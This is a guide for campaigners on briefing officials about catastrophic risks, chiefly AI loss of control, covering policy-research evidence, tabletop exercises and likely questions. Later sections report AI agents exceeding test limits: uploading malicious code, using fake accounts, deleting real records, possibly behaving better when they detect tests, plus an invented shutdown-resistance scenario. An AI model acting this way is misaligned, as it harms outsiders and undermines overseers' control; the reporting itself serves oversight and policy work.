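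None of these studies tested different messengers on civil servants. A reasonable guess is that officials will listen most readily to someone who already advises them, such as their department's chief scientific adviser or a member of an expert panel. A campaigner can ask such a person to check the brief or present the technical part at the meeting. The official should know who arranged the adviser's involvement and who is paying for it.

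### Meetings, emails and documents

The most impressive result for a meeting comes from Brazil, where researchers measured what local governments did. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) studied 1,818 mayors who were going to a national convention. The researchers invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session about letters that remind people to pay their taxes. The presenter explained what an impact evaluation is, described the letters and gave the results of several trials. Mayors took home a printed brief.

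Only 37.9% of the invited mayors came. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked municipal officials whether their town was sending reminder letters. About 32% of towns in the comparison group were, and attending the session raised the probability by 10 percentage points. Across all invited towns, including those whose mayors did not attend, the average increase was about four points.

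The session also changed what the towns' tax officials believed about the letters, so the mayors seem to have passed the information on to their staff. But reminder letters are cheap and bring in money, and a mayor can adopt them after one good meeting without anyone else's permission. An official who wants an emergency power over AI companies has to convince several departments, ministers and Parliament. A proposal for a one-day exercise is much closer to what the Brazilian trial tested.

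Another kind of meeting starts with the policymaker's questions. In the Research-to-Policy Collaboration, trained staff visit congressional offices, find out what they are working on and match them with researchers who can help. Crowley, Scott and colleagues tested this in 2019 with 96 offices and 226 researchers, on policy for children and families (*Lawmakers Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*). They also studied the researchers. Those in the collaboration kept up their contact with policymakers, while those in the comparison group reduced theirs.

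Over six months, 23% more of the offices that received this help introduced bills with language about research evidence, compared with offices that received only publicly available research material. Staff in the assisted offices also valued research about 7% more as a way of understanding an issue, but did not value it more for directly shaping policy or defending a position.

The trial counted a bill as using research if it mentioned a study or called for a new one, so it can't show that the bills became better. It also didn't track whether they became law. In *Improving the Influence of Evidence*, Guillot Wright and Oliver, who evaluated the programme, write that researchers still need more evidence on how such relationships form and what they achieve. The programme let each office choose the question, whereas a campaigner may arrive with a fixed subject. Asking the official which part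 of that subject would be useful brings the campaigner's approach closer to the programme's.

Email is cheaper and can still have some effect. During the first year of Covid-19, Scott and colleagues sent up to 75 emails to each of about 3,000 state legislators on health committees, and compared them with about 1,000 who received none. Each email linked to a one- or two-page fact sheet by a researcher, who answered any replies. Legislators who received the emails published 24% more social media posts about Covid-19 that used research language.

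Each of these mailings also led to about two substantial exchanges between the researcher and a legislator or staff member, such as a request for a meeting. If each mailing went to all 3,000 offices, that is fewer than one exchange per thousand offices. This is a good result for a researcher with a mailing list, but a campaigner who needs to reach one particular official would probably do better to phone, find an introduction or write a personal letter.

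### Length and opening lines

None of these experiments compared a short brief with a long one. The usual advice to keep a brief to one page comes mainly from surveys. *Effectively communicating with local policymakers* (Dodson, Parks and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey in which policymakers said they read 27% of the material they receive in detail and never get to 35% of it. The short documents in the successful trials came with a meeting or a personal email, so their length may have had little effect on the results.

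A single page is still a sensible default because it forces the writer to choose what matters. It also needs supporting material, since officials have to justify their decisions to colleagues. *Pathways to Linking Science and Policy in the Field of Global Risk* (Rios Rojas, Richards and Rhodes), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, suggests a one-page brief with a longer report. The official can read the brief and pass the report to an analyst.

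*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports a large experiment on what to put at the top of a briefing, using AI as the subject. Two political scientists and an AI think tank emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices, randomly assigning each office one of six messages. Two of the messages told a story, two gave expert information with a fact sheet, and two described the think tank. Each pair had one message about economic and technological competition and one about ethics.

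One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. Another was about competition between the United States and China. All the emails invited the office to a webinar in December 2021. The researchers counted an office as engaged if someone clicked on the story, the fact sheet or the link to register for the webinar, or attended the webinar.

Compared with the emails about the organisation, expert information increased engagement by 28% and stories increased it by 34%. That difference is too small to show that either works better. Legislators were also as interested in ethics as in economics. The clearest lesson is that describing your organisation is a poor way to begin, although many campaigners do so.

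A click is a very weak sign of influence. An assistant may have opened the email instead of the legislator, and whoever clicked may not have agreed with it or remembered it a week later. Both percentages are relative. If 3% of offices had engaged with the plain email, for example, a 34% increase would bring that to about 4%.

The emails went out in late 2021, a year before the release of ChatGPT, when AI was new to most legislators. Schiff and Schiff report that offices in states that had not yet passed AI laws were more likely to engage, so the effect may be smaller now that far more people have views about AI. They also found that party made no difference to interest in the ethical messages, but this result may be out of date too, because Jacobson and colleagues think AI policy has become more partisan since 2022.

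*When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire* (Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues, 2021) found that stories could also reduce state legislators' support for childcare policies. Dodson and colleagues gave local elected officials in the United States one of four briefs about using planning rules to reduce obesity: a plain summary, a story, a presentation of risks with simple comparisons and pictures, or a combination of the story and the comparisons. The officials rated all four about equally, and 42% said they were likely to use the one they saw.

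Only 331 of the 7,950 officials whom Dodson and colleagues invited finished the survey, so the results describe people who were unusually willing to read a brief. Still, a campaigner need not worry much about whether to begin with a story or a statistic. Two sentences about a real incident, followed by the gap it exposed, give an official most of the benefit of both.

### Choosing the evidence

*Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?* (Lee, 2021) found that American state and local policymakers moved towards expert evidence whether or not it suited their party. The national survey presented established expert findings on three policy debates, some chosen to be more welcome to Republicans and others to Democrats. Lee compared policymakers who saw the evidence with others who had not, and also compared the same people's answers before and after seeing it. Hicks and colleagues, in *Reproducing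 Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?*, found the study "nearly perfectly replicable".

Zelizer's briefings, however, mainly persuaded legislators who already tended to support the bill's sponsor, and had little effect on the rest. The two findings are compatible, because a legislator can accept a fact in a survey and still refuse to back a rival's bill. Likewise, an official may accept that AI agents can resist shutdown and still have good reasons to spend the department's money elsewhere.

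Lee also used findings that experts largely agree on, whereas they disagree about the probability of extinction. The brief should therefore rest on narrower facts that are easier to check, such as what an AI agent did in a particular test, and present the probability as a disputed judgement.

Local figures seem to help. In the survey by Dodson and colleagues, 92% of respondents said that data about their own area was important in deciding what to work on, and those respondents were much more likely to say they would use the brief. In *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data*, Purtle, Nelson and colleagues (2022) found that adding economic evidence and local data to material about childhood trauma affected state legislators differently depending on their party. So local data is worth including, but it won't appeal to everyone equally.

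Evidence that a measure works can come from abroad. In a separate experiment by Hjort and colleagues, 764 Brazilian municipal officials could give up some of their lottery tickets to learn the results of a study on early childhood programmes. They were willing to give up more tickets for large studies than for small ones, but no more for studies from countries with incomes closer to Brazil's. About a quarter did not change their estimates after seeing a result. For a brief on power cuts, this suggests using British figures to show who would suffer and the best available trial, from any country, to show whether the remedy works.

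### Timing

*Strategies for effective dissemination of research to United States policymakers*, a systematic review, notes that policymakers may have only weeks or months to champion a measure, while academic research usually takes years. Scott and colleagues chose subjects that legislative staff were already asking about, which probably helped. But their emails were also short, personal and frequent, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from good timing.

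Camp and colleagues suggest that their lobbyists may have failed partly because they arrived after the bills had taken shape. An official has even less room to change a policy once ministers have agreed it. In the UK, the Cabinet Office plans to change how it chooses risk scenarios from 2027, so a brief about scenarios is more useful before the new method is settled.

Rios Rojas and colleagues recommend timing advice by working back from the official calendar. In their example, an expert on biological weapons offers advice in July because the countries in the Biological Weapons Convention meet in December. Campaigners can't know when a disaster will be in the news, but they can keep a finished brief ready and rewrite only the line that explains why the subject matters now. Space scientists had a scenario ready when volcanic ash led British officials to look for neglected risks.

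### Evidence that fits a policy story

In 2009 the criminologist Alex Stevens worked alongside a team of UK policy-making civil servants and recorded how they used evidence. Stevens's 2011 article *Telling Policy Stories* describes people who were strongly committed to evidence but had far too much of it. Much of the academic research also did not answer the questions they had to settle.

The officials dealt with this by building a story about what the problem was and why a proposed policy would solve it. They looked for evidence to make the story persuasive, especially "killer charts", single images that seemed to settle an argument. They often removed mentions of uncertainty about the research methods. A clear story helped get a policy accepted and helped the career of the official who told it. Information about social inequality tended to be left out because it did not suit policies meant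 to look tough.

This is one researcher's account of one team, so it can't show how common the behaviour is, but it does explain why a better report may fail to change anything. An official may find a study convincing and still have no use for it, because it doesn't support any policy the department could adopt. Another department may then use the same study for a different purpose. For instance, a chart of rapidly improving AI systems can be used to argue for safeguards or for building British AI faster.

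The brief should connect the evidence to the proposed action, so that an official would have trouble using one without the other. It should also give the range and its caveat together in the main text, as in "between 0.2% and 1% over five years, on our judgement", because someone will probably delete a range left in a footnote.

In their guidance, Rios Rojas and colleagues agree with Stevens that usefulness matters. They tell researchers to turn their work into specific recommendations and frame these in a "palatable" way. They advise against jargon and suggest asking someone from another field to read the draft. They also warn that officials may mistake an estimate for a calculated result unless researchers label it. More unusually, they suggest that anyone who asks for more resources for one thing could say what should receive less, which would please a finance official.

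Some of their other advice suits politicians better. Their checklist includes showing policymakers that a recommendation won't lose them votes and will help their legacy. Civil servants don't stand for election, and the argument would probably embarrass them. The guidance is a good record of what researchers think has worked for them. It draws on a survey, interviews and a 26-person focus group of the centre's own experts, but only one policymaker.

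The guidance's most practical suggestion is to test recommendations on former civil servants. They can point out that a proposal belongs to another department, or that officials rejected it two years ago. Their knowledge of how their old team works may be out of date, so it is worth asking two. For meetings with the Cabinet Office, the guidance also recommends following a script, which reduces the chance of an expert overstating the risk under pressure.

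### Using a tabletop exercise

A tabletop exercise lets officials discover a problem for themselves. They talk through an imaginary emergency while a facilitator reveals new events. Participants have to use their actual plans, contacts and legal powers, so someone who says "we would tell the company to stop" then has to consider who would tell it, and under which law.

The organisers first choose one or two decisions to test and invite the people who would make them. About twenty participants is enough for the payments and power scenario in the worked example. A department should chair the day, because it will have to act on the results, but an outside group can write the scenario and provide a technical expert. The morning might run like this:

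| Time | What the facilitator announces | What participants have to decide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9.30 | A software supplier says its AI agents have reversed two attempts to shut them down. | Who takes the call, and who else needs to know? |
| 10.15 | Card payments are failing and several regions have power cuts. | Which department leads, and what powers does it have? |
| 11.15 | The supplier can suspend every agent, but some hospital systems would also stop. | Who makes the choice, and on whose advice? |
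| 12.00 | Copies of the agents appear on computers abroad. | Which governments should the UK contact, and what can it ask them to do? |

Two people take notes on every delay, disagreement and missing phone number. In the afternoon, the group reviews the notes and assigns each problem to a named person with a deadline. The facilitator should not help participants who get stuck, because those sticking points are the main result.

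There is reasonable evidence that exercises teach the people who attend them. *What is the value of health emergency preparedness exercises?* (Elena Skryabina and colleagues, 2017) reviewed research on health emergencies and found that exercises improved participants' knowledge and exposed gaps in plans. It found much less evidence on whether organisations then handled real emergencies better.

British experience before Covid-19 is discouraging. In February 2016 health officials held a tabletop exercise called Alice about an outbreak of MERS, a disease caused by another coronavirus. The exercise raised questions about protective equipment, quarantine and contact tracing, all of which caused trouble in 2020. Cygnus, a much larger exercise on pandemic influenza, followed that October and produced 22 recommendations. The government had completed only eight by June 2020.

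People often credit Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise about a smallpox attack, with persuading the US government to buy enough vaccine for the whole population, but the anthrax attacks a few months later could explain the purchase on their own. Exercises seem to be good at finding gaps, but somebody still has to close them. To see whether the exercise changed anything, the organisers can compare the department's written plan from before it with the version six months later.

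### Details to leave out

A brief should omit distractions, such as the history of the field, a description of every method and a list of other risks. Less often, it will also need to omit information that could help someone cause the disaster it is meant to prevent. Biosecurity specialists call this an information hazard, and they have thought about it more than most because a published experiment can also serve as instructions.

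*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Gregory Lewis and colleagues, 2019) recommends considering the danger before starting the work, then asking how much the information would help people with good intentions and how much it would help people with bad ones. It suggests releasing the information in the way that most disadvantages people with bad intentions. A health official needs to know that a small team might be able to make a virus spread more easily, how many people could fall ill, and which safeguard is missing. The official doesn't need to know the specific mutation, the laboratory method or the name of the supplier that fails to check its customers.

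Even a general warning about a weapon can interest people who would use it. In a 1999 memo, Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, wrote that his group had become aware of biological weapons because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. Campaigners should therefore not stress how cheap or simple an attack would be, or hint at a secret method to make the briefing more exciting.

The same caution applies to AI and infrastructure. The writer can report that testers got an agent to evade monitoring but leave out the instructions they used, or report that some electricity companies rely on a single supplier but not name the company with the weakest protection. Officials forward documents, and people can request them under freedom of information law, so it is safest to assume that a brief will become public.

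Sometimes the dangerous detail is the thing that needs fixing. The campaigner can then describe the problem in general terms, ask the official for a secure way to share the rest, and have a specialist check the brief before sending it. But the brief is useless if the official can't tell what is vulnerable or who could fix it. To decide what to leave out, the campaigner can remove each sensitive detail and check whether the official could still make the same decision.

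### A one-page brief, line by line

The example briefing below is for a DSIT official who works on AI risks. It uses the invented scenario from the worked example, and its figures for probability and staff time are illustrative. It is roughly 200 words long, so it fits on a single page with room for white space. A version for a legislator could keep most of the text, but would replace the request with one that a legislator can act on.

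| Line | Example text | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Title | Could the UK suspend AI agents in an emergency? | Names a decision the department might face |
| Main point | We can find no published procedure for ordering an AI company to suspend its agents. A one-day exercise would show whether existing powers are enough. | Gives the gap and the remedy to someone who reads no further |
| Why now | In summer 2026, companies and the AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents had acted outside their intended limits. | Starts from real events |
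| Scenario | Agents that maintain computers at banks and electricity companies resist shutdown. Card payments fail for ten days and several regions have rolling power cuts. | Describes harm that officials can plan for |
| Likelihood | Between 0.2% and 1% over five years, on our judgement, with low confidence. | Keeps the number, period and uncertainty together |
| Worst outcome | People might never regain control. Many AI scientists think this could end in human extinction. An exercise would not prevent that. | States the larger concern without overselling the proposal |
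| Existing work | DSIT's AI risk register includes loss of control, and the AI Security Institute tests advanced models. | Shows that the writer knows what the department already does |
| Who is involved | DSIT would lead, with the Treasury, the energy department and one AI company. | Prevents each department from leaving it to another |
| Options | Change nothing; ask departments for written comments; or hold the exercise. | Lets the official compare the proposal with cheaper ones |
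| Cost | About 30 working days: 20 people for one day, plus ten days of preparation. | Allows a manager to judge whether the team has time |
| Request | Could your team spend 30 minutes with us in January checking whether this scenario is realistic? | Asks for something the official can agree to |
| Sources and contact | Links to three sources and the full scenario; the author's name, employer, funder and phone number. | Lets colleagues check the claims and see who is making them |

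## Answering the questions officials ask

An official will probably spend much of a 30-minute meeting asking questions, many of them predictable. García Martínez recorded several while briefing British parliamentarians for ControlAI. A campaigner who writes as Orpheus had 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staffers in May and June 2023, while at the Center for AI Safety, and described them in *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a dialogue with another writer, hath. Members of Congress also questioned AI executives and academics at a House subcommittee roundtable on 16 April 2026, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026).

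These accounts all describe legislators and their staff. Orpheus also met some people from executive agencies, but wrote only about Congress. Civil servants keep their opinions on policy private, so few are likely to publish an account of meeting a campaigner. The Spanish and Warwick interviews are the closest substitute, but in them the officials only answered questions. Civil servants will probably ask the same things as legislators, with more interest in evidence, cost and which department is responsible.

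Each suggested answer takes less than a minute to say and fits the evidence as of early December 2026. Anyone using them in 2027 should check the facts about AI again.

### Is this science fiction?

Orpheus expected staffers to laugh at the idea of extinction, but very few had firm views, and some already worried about something like Skynet, the AI in the *Terminator* films. People who think talk of extinction sounds like fiction may have found AI products disappointing. In 2025 a British staffer told García Martínez that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!"

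A short answer is: "An AI takeover has never happened, so that part is a forecast. But this year AI agents that were meant to attack a practice network attacked real organisations instead. The UK's AI Security Institute saw something similar in its tests."

The best-documented case comes from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. In September 2026 it published an assessment of four incidents during cybersecurity tests. In one, the company asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. It told the model that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it connected. Mythos 5 found a free email service, used it to register with a public library of software, and uploaded a malicious package there. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used a password or similar credential from one of them to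 get into a security company's database.

Mythos 5 kept writing in its reasoning that this was a simulation. Anthropic reran the test from several points with clearer signs that the internet was real, and the model carried on until the evidence was unambiguous.

A British official may care more about the AI Security Institute's tests of the same model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the test's limits in ways that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

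A sceptical official could reply that these were badly designed tests. The testers had told the models to hack something and switched off the safeguards used in the public versions. Anthropic's tests were set up incorrectly, and the institute had deliberately left internet access on. In its own four incidents, Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence, no cooperation between agents and no goal beyond the exercise. It thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use.

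These are good points, and a campaigner should mention them before the official does. The incidents show that an AI agent can harm outsiders while doing a task, despite signs that it should stop. They don't show an AI system trying to gain power for itself, so a campaigner shouldn't present them as a small takeover.

### How likely is it, and when?

An official who asks how likely an AI catastrophe is usually needs to know whether other work can come first. A useful answer separates current AI systems from those that companies may build next: "The risk of a catastrophe from this summer's systems was probably low. For the next five years, serious estimates run from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2, and I can't tell you which is right."

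The first sentence has support from outside the industry. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rated the risk from misalignment (AI systems acting against their developers' intentions) in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in the previous report (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, reviewed this part of the report in October. Its reviewers thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and they gave much less credit to the company's safeguards and training (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

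If limited ability is the main protection, the risk may not stay "low" for long. The reviewers also called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their own review was fairly light and relied only on that report. Anthropic could have stopped them from publishing, although it removed nothing.

In November METR looked at a different danger, that AI could speed up AI research so much that people struggle to keep up. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

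An official may have heard that newer models behave better. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. That is a big improvement, but the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Nobody knows what they would have done on the real internet. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the AI Security Institute disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from the newer models being better at noticing tests.

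### Who says so, and are company heads exaggerating to raise money?

Officials have to record where a claim came from, and a company that needs investors is an awkward source. García Martínez considers it fair to be suspicious of such a company's warnings, but replies that scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak freely, have given the same ones. So have current and former employees, some of whom were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares.

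A campaigner might say, "Some of the people selling AI may be exaggerating, so I wouldn't rely on them. Scientists who aren't selling it have given the same warning, and government testers have seen some of the worrying behaviour themselves."

Company heads also have reasons to play the danger down. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026), the company's first account of the break-ins, described them in July as closer to operational failures. In September Anthropic withdrew that explanation and said its models had behaved recklessly. It had also written to Congress that the incidents were not evidence of "misaligned goals", and later walked that back. Nathan Calvin, a critic of AI companies, includes the letter in a list of complaints that Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

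In September, the television interviewer Anderson Cooper asked Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, whether he believed AI could kill all humans. So8res (2026) complains in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* that Amodei changed the subject and then said the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". This is an odd answer from someone trying to frighten people into investing, but it would make sense for a company that wants people to think its technology is powerful and its own products are safe. Anthropic filed papers for its stock market listing in October, so it had plenty of reason to want both.

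A company may also want to shape the law. Calvin's list includes a draft bill from Anthropic that would have overridden parts of state AI laws and made it very hard for the federal government to block an AI system. An official can therefore give more weight to a company's admissions of its own failures than to its predictions about the technology. Even an admission can serve as advertising, though, because a model that can break into a security company is obviously capable.

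The official may also know of experts who disagree. At the April roundtable, Eli Crane, a Republican congressman, asked whether anyone on the panel thought the AI race might mean "engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, replied, "I don't think it's going to kill us." But he also wanted the government to fund AI safety research seriously, because people need to know much more about how the models work. A campaigner can quote both points to an official who doesn't believe AI will cause extinction but might support more testing.

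### Would a company's board not stop it?

One parliamentarian told García Martínez that if a company were building something unacceptably dangerous, "the board will stop it". People often leave such an assumption unspoken and say only that the disaster won't happen, so García Martínez recommends asking why they think so. The suggested follow-up question, whether boards always work perfectly, could sound like a trap. Asking "How would the board find out?" is more useful because the official may not have thought about it.

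A short answer is, "It might, if it found out in time. Anthropic discovered one of its break-ins about seven months after it happened. Aircraft makers have boards too, but the Civil Aviation Authority still regulates them."

That break-in happened in January 2026. Anthropic missed it when it first searched about 141,000 test transcripts, then found it in August while collecting material for METR. The company's checks before release had also given no warning of misbehaviour as serious as Mythos 5's, and a board can't act on a danger that the company's tests miss.

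Another difficulty is that a company that stops may fall behind its competitors. According to Calvin's list, Anthropic has dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it can't give enough assurance about the risks. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. In reply to Calvin, Amodei also listed decisions that had cost the company money, such as delaying a powerful model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. It would therefore be wrong to tell an official that AI companies never show restraint.

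Outside evaluators can help a board and the public learn about problems. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that a METR team now has access similar to an employee's and will publish its findings. Amodei compares this with the supervisors who work inside banks, but an official who knows banking will see that those supervisors have legal powers that METR lacks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff, that it has social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has.

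In May, METR (2026) publicly criticised an earlier Anthropic report for not adequately supporting its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. But in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what kind of evidence was missing. That helps, but an official who has to justify a decision can't inspect the missing evidence.

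Campaigners usually can't show that a board knew about a serious danger and let the work continue, because board discussions are private.

### Must an AI be conscious or evil to do this?

García Martínez found that this misconception could quietly derail a conversation, and sometimes corrects it before anyone asks. The answer can be short: "No. It only has to pursue a goal in a way that harms people, and be capable enough that we can't stop it."

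Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) gives a helpful, harmless example of an AI system that developers trained to play a racing game by rewarding it for points. It learned to go round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Developers train an AI model on data and reward good results rather than writing its behaviour line by line, so they may get whatever earned the reward instead of what they intended. British parliamentarians were very surprised to learn from García Martínez that when AI systems deceive people or resist shutdown, no engineer has programmed them to do it.

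One of Anthropic's four incidents shows the same problem with real victims. The model Claude Opus 4.7 was meant to target a fictional company but found a real one with the same name. It recognised the company was real but assumed the company was part of the exercise, then downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The harm came from a mistaken assumption, as when a contractor demolishes the wrong house. When Anthropic reran parts of the test with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

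Some philosophers think consciousness matters for a different reason. Brookings cites Shannon Vallor's argument that general intelligence requires the ability to feel, which today's language models lack. If she is right, superintelligence may need a different technology, but a system doesn't need feelings to shut down a bank's computers.

Campaigners can cause this misunderstanding themselves by saying that an AI "wanted" to escape or "believed" it was in a simulation. Anthropic made a similar mistake in July, when it relied on what Mythos 5 wrote about its situation to make claims about what the model believed. The company later said those claims were too strong. It is safer to tell an official what the system did and wrote.

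The claim that reckless agents could lead to a permanent loss of control is still an inference about future systems. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, the Anthropic researcher evhub (2025) considered most current models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about later ones. An official can accept that an agent might delete the wrong records without accepting that one might end civilisation, so the campaigner will need a separate argument for the second claim.

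### What about harms happening now?

Crane's question about destruction was unusual at the roundtable. Other members asked about federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots, fake pornographic images of real people, AI's energy use, and military systems that might refuse an order to kill. Congressional staffers also asked Orpheus what to do about deepfakes. An official who already works on one of these problems may suspect the campaigner wants to take staff or money away from that work.

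The campaigner could say, "Those harms are real, and I'm not asking you to stop working on them. Some measures would help with both those harms and existential risk, such as making companies report serious incidents. I'll tell you which measures wouldn't."

Brookings makes the case for putting present harms first. It accepts that superintelligent AI could be extremely dangerous, but argued in July 2025 that the possibility was remote and that policymakers with limited resources should spend most of their time on urgent problems. It also thought that research on today's misbehaving systems might help with more dangerous ones later. (Meta, which develops AI, gives money to Brookings, and Brookings says that this did not influence the article.)

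Events have since weakened its argument about timing. Brookings wrote that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents could soon do AI research as well as an ordinary human technician. About 15 months later, Calvin's list included Anthropic's own estimate that Claude was leading 26% of the company's AI development work. An official who remembers the 2025 view that there was plenty of time may not know how much has changed.

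The argument about resources is much stronger, because a team with one vacancy has to choose between work on fake images and work on loss of control. The campaigner should be ready to say what the team could postpone, or to look for a department with more capacity.

### Why should our country act if the United States or China will not?

Staffers asked Orpheus how the United States could regulate AI without stifling innovation or losing to China. Three years later Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, warned the roundtable that America could lose its competitive edge if Congress failed to act on national security concerns. Another member asked how congressional districts could attract AI companies. Officials in a smaller country may worry that acting alone would hurt the economy and that it would achieve nothing.

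For the UK, an answer might be: "We can't control what American and Chinese companies build. But we can test the systems used here and prepare for them to fail, and both are worth doing even if nobody joins us. Limits on the most dangerous systems do need other countries."

The AI Security Institute's work shows what one country can do. It tested an American company's model and published its concerns in August, and Anthropic then investigated the same behaviour itself. In the United States, AI companies including Anthropic have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with outside auditors or evaluators. A pledge is weaker than a law, but this one makes it harder to argue that Britain would be alone in asking for outside checks.

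This answer works much better for preparedness than for a ban. A British ban would affect Google DeepMind's researchers in London, but Google could move their work abroad. And if people lost control of an AI system in California or Beijing, Britain's restrictions might not protect anyone in Britain. A campaigner for a ban therefore has to explain how it could become international and how countries would check that others were complying, even though nobody can promise that China would agree.

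### Whose job is it?

Sometimes the official hopes to hear that existential risk is somebody else's job. Orpheus met many staffers who seemed sincerely worried about extinction but had no plans to work on it, and were glad that someone else was. About 10% of the offices were thinking about introducing or helping with legislation. Orpheus counted only about four staffers who cared a lot and were in a good position to help.

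In the UK, a campaigner can say, "DSIT is responsible for the AI risk itself. Your part is whatever would fail in your area. If you look after electricity, that means a power cut caused by AI agents."

This fits the public record, although ministers have not named anyone to coordinate the response if several sectors failed together. The campaigner can ask the official whom they would phone first in that case, then ask an official in the other department the same question. If the answers differ, both officials would benefit from knowing that.

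In the United States, a Senate subcommittee on disaster management held a hearing on 30 September titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". METR's president testified there (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). The hearing might persuade an American emergency planner that AI isn't only a matter for technology policy, although it doesn't give any agency a new duty.

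Legislators and officials need different answers. At the roundtable, the law professor Spencer Overton told members that their constituents expect them, rather than companies, to provide protection. An official who heard this would only become surer that the job belongs to someone else, because officials have no constituents and can't pass laws.

### What can I do about it?

A parliamentarian once interrupted García Martínez to ask this, adding, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." García Martínez has since tried to mention possible next steps much earlier in the conversation, before the problem starts to feel hopeless.

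Congressional staffers often asked Orpheus for draft legislation. Orpheus had none, and later thought bringing some would have made people take the proposals more seriously. A civil servant can't introduce a bill, but might welcome a paragraph for a risk assessment or a draft plan for an exercise. You could tell an official, "You could tell us whether this scenario is realistic, and who else should see it. That won't remove the risk, but it would show whether anyone has a plan."

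Officials may also ask this question as a polite way of saying that nothing will work. Some parliamentarians told García Martínez that if governments could not even get videos of suicides off the internet, they had no chance of managing something as powerful as advanced AI. García Martínez replies that this is a reason to act early, because nobody can uninvent a technology after its release. That is a good reply for systems that companies have not built yet. For systems already in use, a better reply would mention a precaution that still helps, such as making sure engineers can restart a power station without the computers that AI agents maintain.

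### How the questions change for pandemics and food shocks

García Martínez and Orpheus were talking about AI, so the table's questions about other risks are educated guesses. The answers are written for a British official.

| Question about AI | For a pandemic | For a food shock |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is this science fiction? | "Haven't we just had one?" Yes, but that doesn't protect us from the next. The national register gives a 5–25% chance over five years. | "When did this last happen?" The eruption of Tambora in 1815 led to failed harvests in Europe and North America the next year. |
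| Who says so, and who profits? | Vaccine makers may gain from warnings, so start with the government's own assessment. | Farming groups may use the risk to argue for subsidies, so look for evidence from people who don't receive them. |
| Would a board not stop it? | "Don't laboratories have safety committees?" They do, but a committee can't prevent a natural outbreak. | "Won't we just buy food abroad?" Usually, but exporters may keep it for themselves, as India did with most of its wheat in 2022. |
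| Must it be conscious or evil? | "Would someone have to release it deliberately?" No. It could be natural or an accident. | "Would it take a nuclear war?" No. A large volcanic eruption could do it. |
| What about harms now? | Better ventilation and protective equipment also help with ordinary winter illness. | Families who can't afford food need money now. A plan for failed harvests won't help them. |
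| What if other countries do nothing? | Vaccines and hospital beds still protect people here. | Stocks still protect people here, but buying them during a shortage raises prices for poorer countries. |
| Whose job is it? | The health department leads, but schools and borders belong to others. | The food and farming department leads, but needs help with transport and energy. |

The first question is usually easier for these risks because the official can look at past disasters. The campaigner is also less likely to be the best-informed person in the room. Someone who has spent 20 years on infectious disease will quickly notice a confident mistake about how a virus spreads. With food, it may be hard to get anyone to discuss the worst case at all, as Sevilla found in Spain.

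If an official asks how somebody would engineer a pandemic, the campaigner can name the missing safeguard but should leave out the method, as in a written brief.

### Saying "I don't know"

An official will eventually ask something the campaigner can't answer. García Martínez thinks parliamentarians trust competence more than confidence, because so many people come to Parliament sounding sure of themselves. She describes competence as knowing the details of your own field, saying how certain you are, and admitting when a question falls outside your expertise, for example by saying "this isn't my area of expertise, so take it with a pinch of salt".

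This is one campaigner's experience with politicians, not an experimental result. It probably applies at least as much to officials, who may have to defend what they heard to a colleague who knows the subject. If one answer turns out to be a bluff, the official has reason to doubt the others. Admitting ignorance also helps the official tell which claims the campaigner is prepared to stand behind.

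Saying "I don't know" works only if the campaigner knows the basics. Someone who proposes an exercise on AI agents but can't explain what an agent is will not gain trust by admitting it. "I don't know" also gives the official nothing to write down. A better answer includes what is known, who might know the rest, and when the campaigner will reply.

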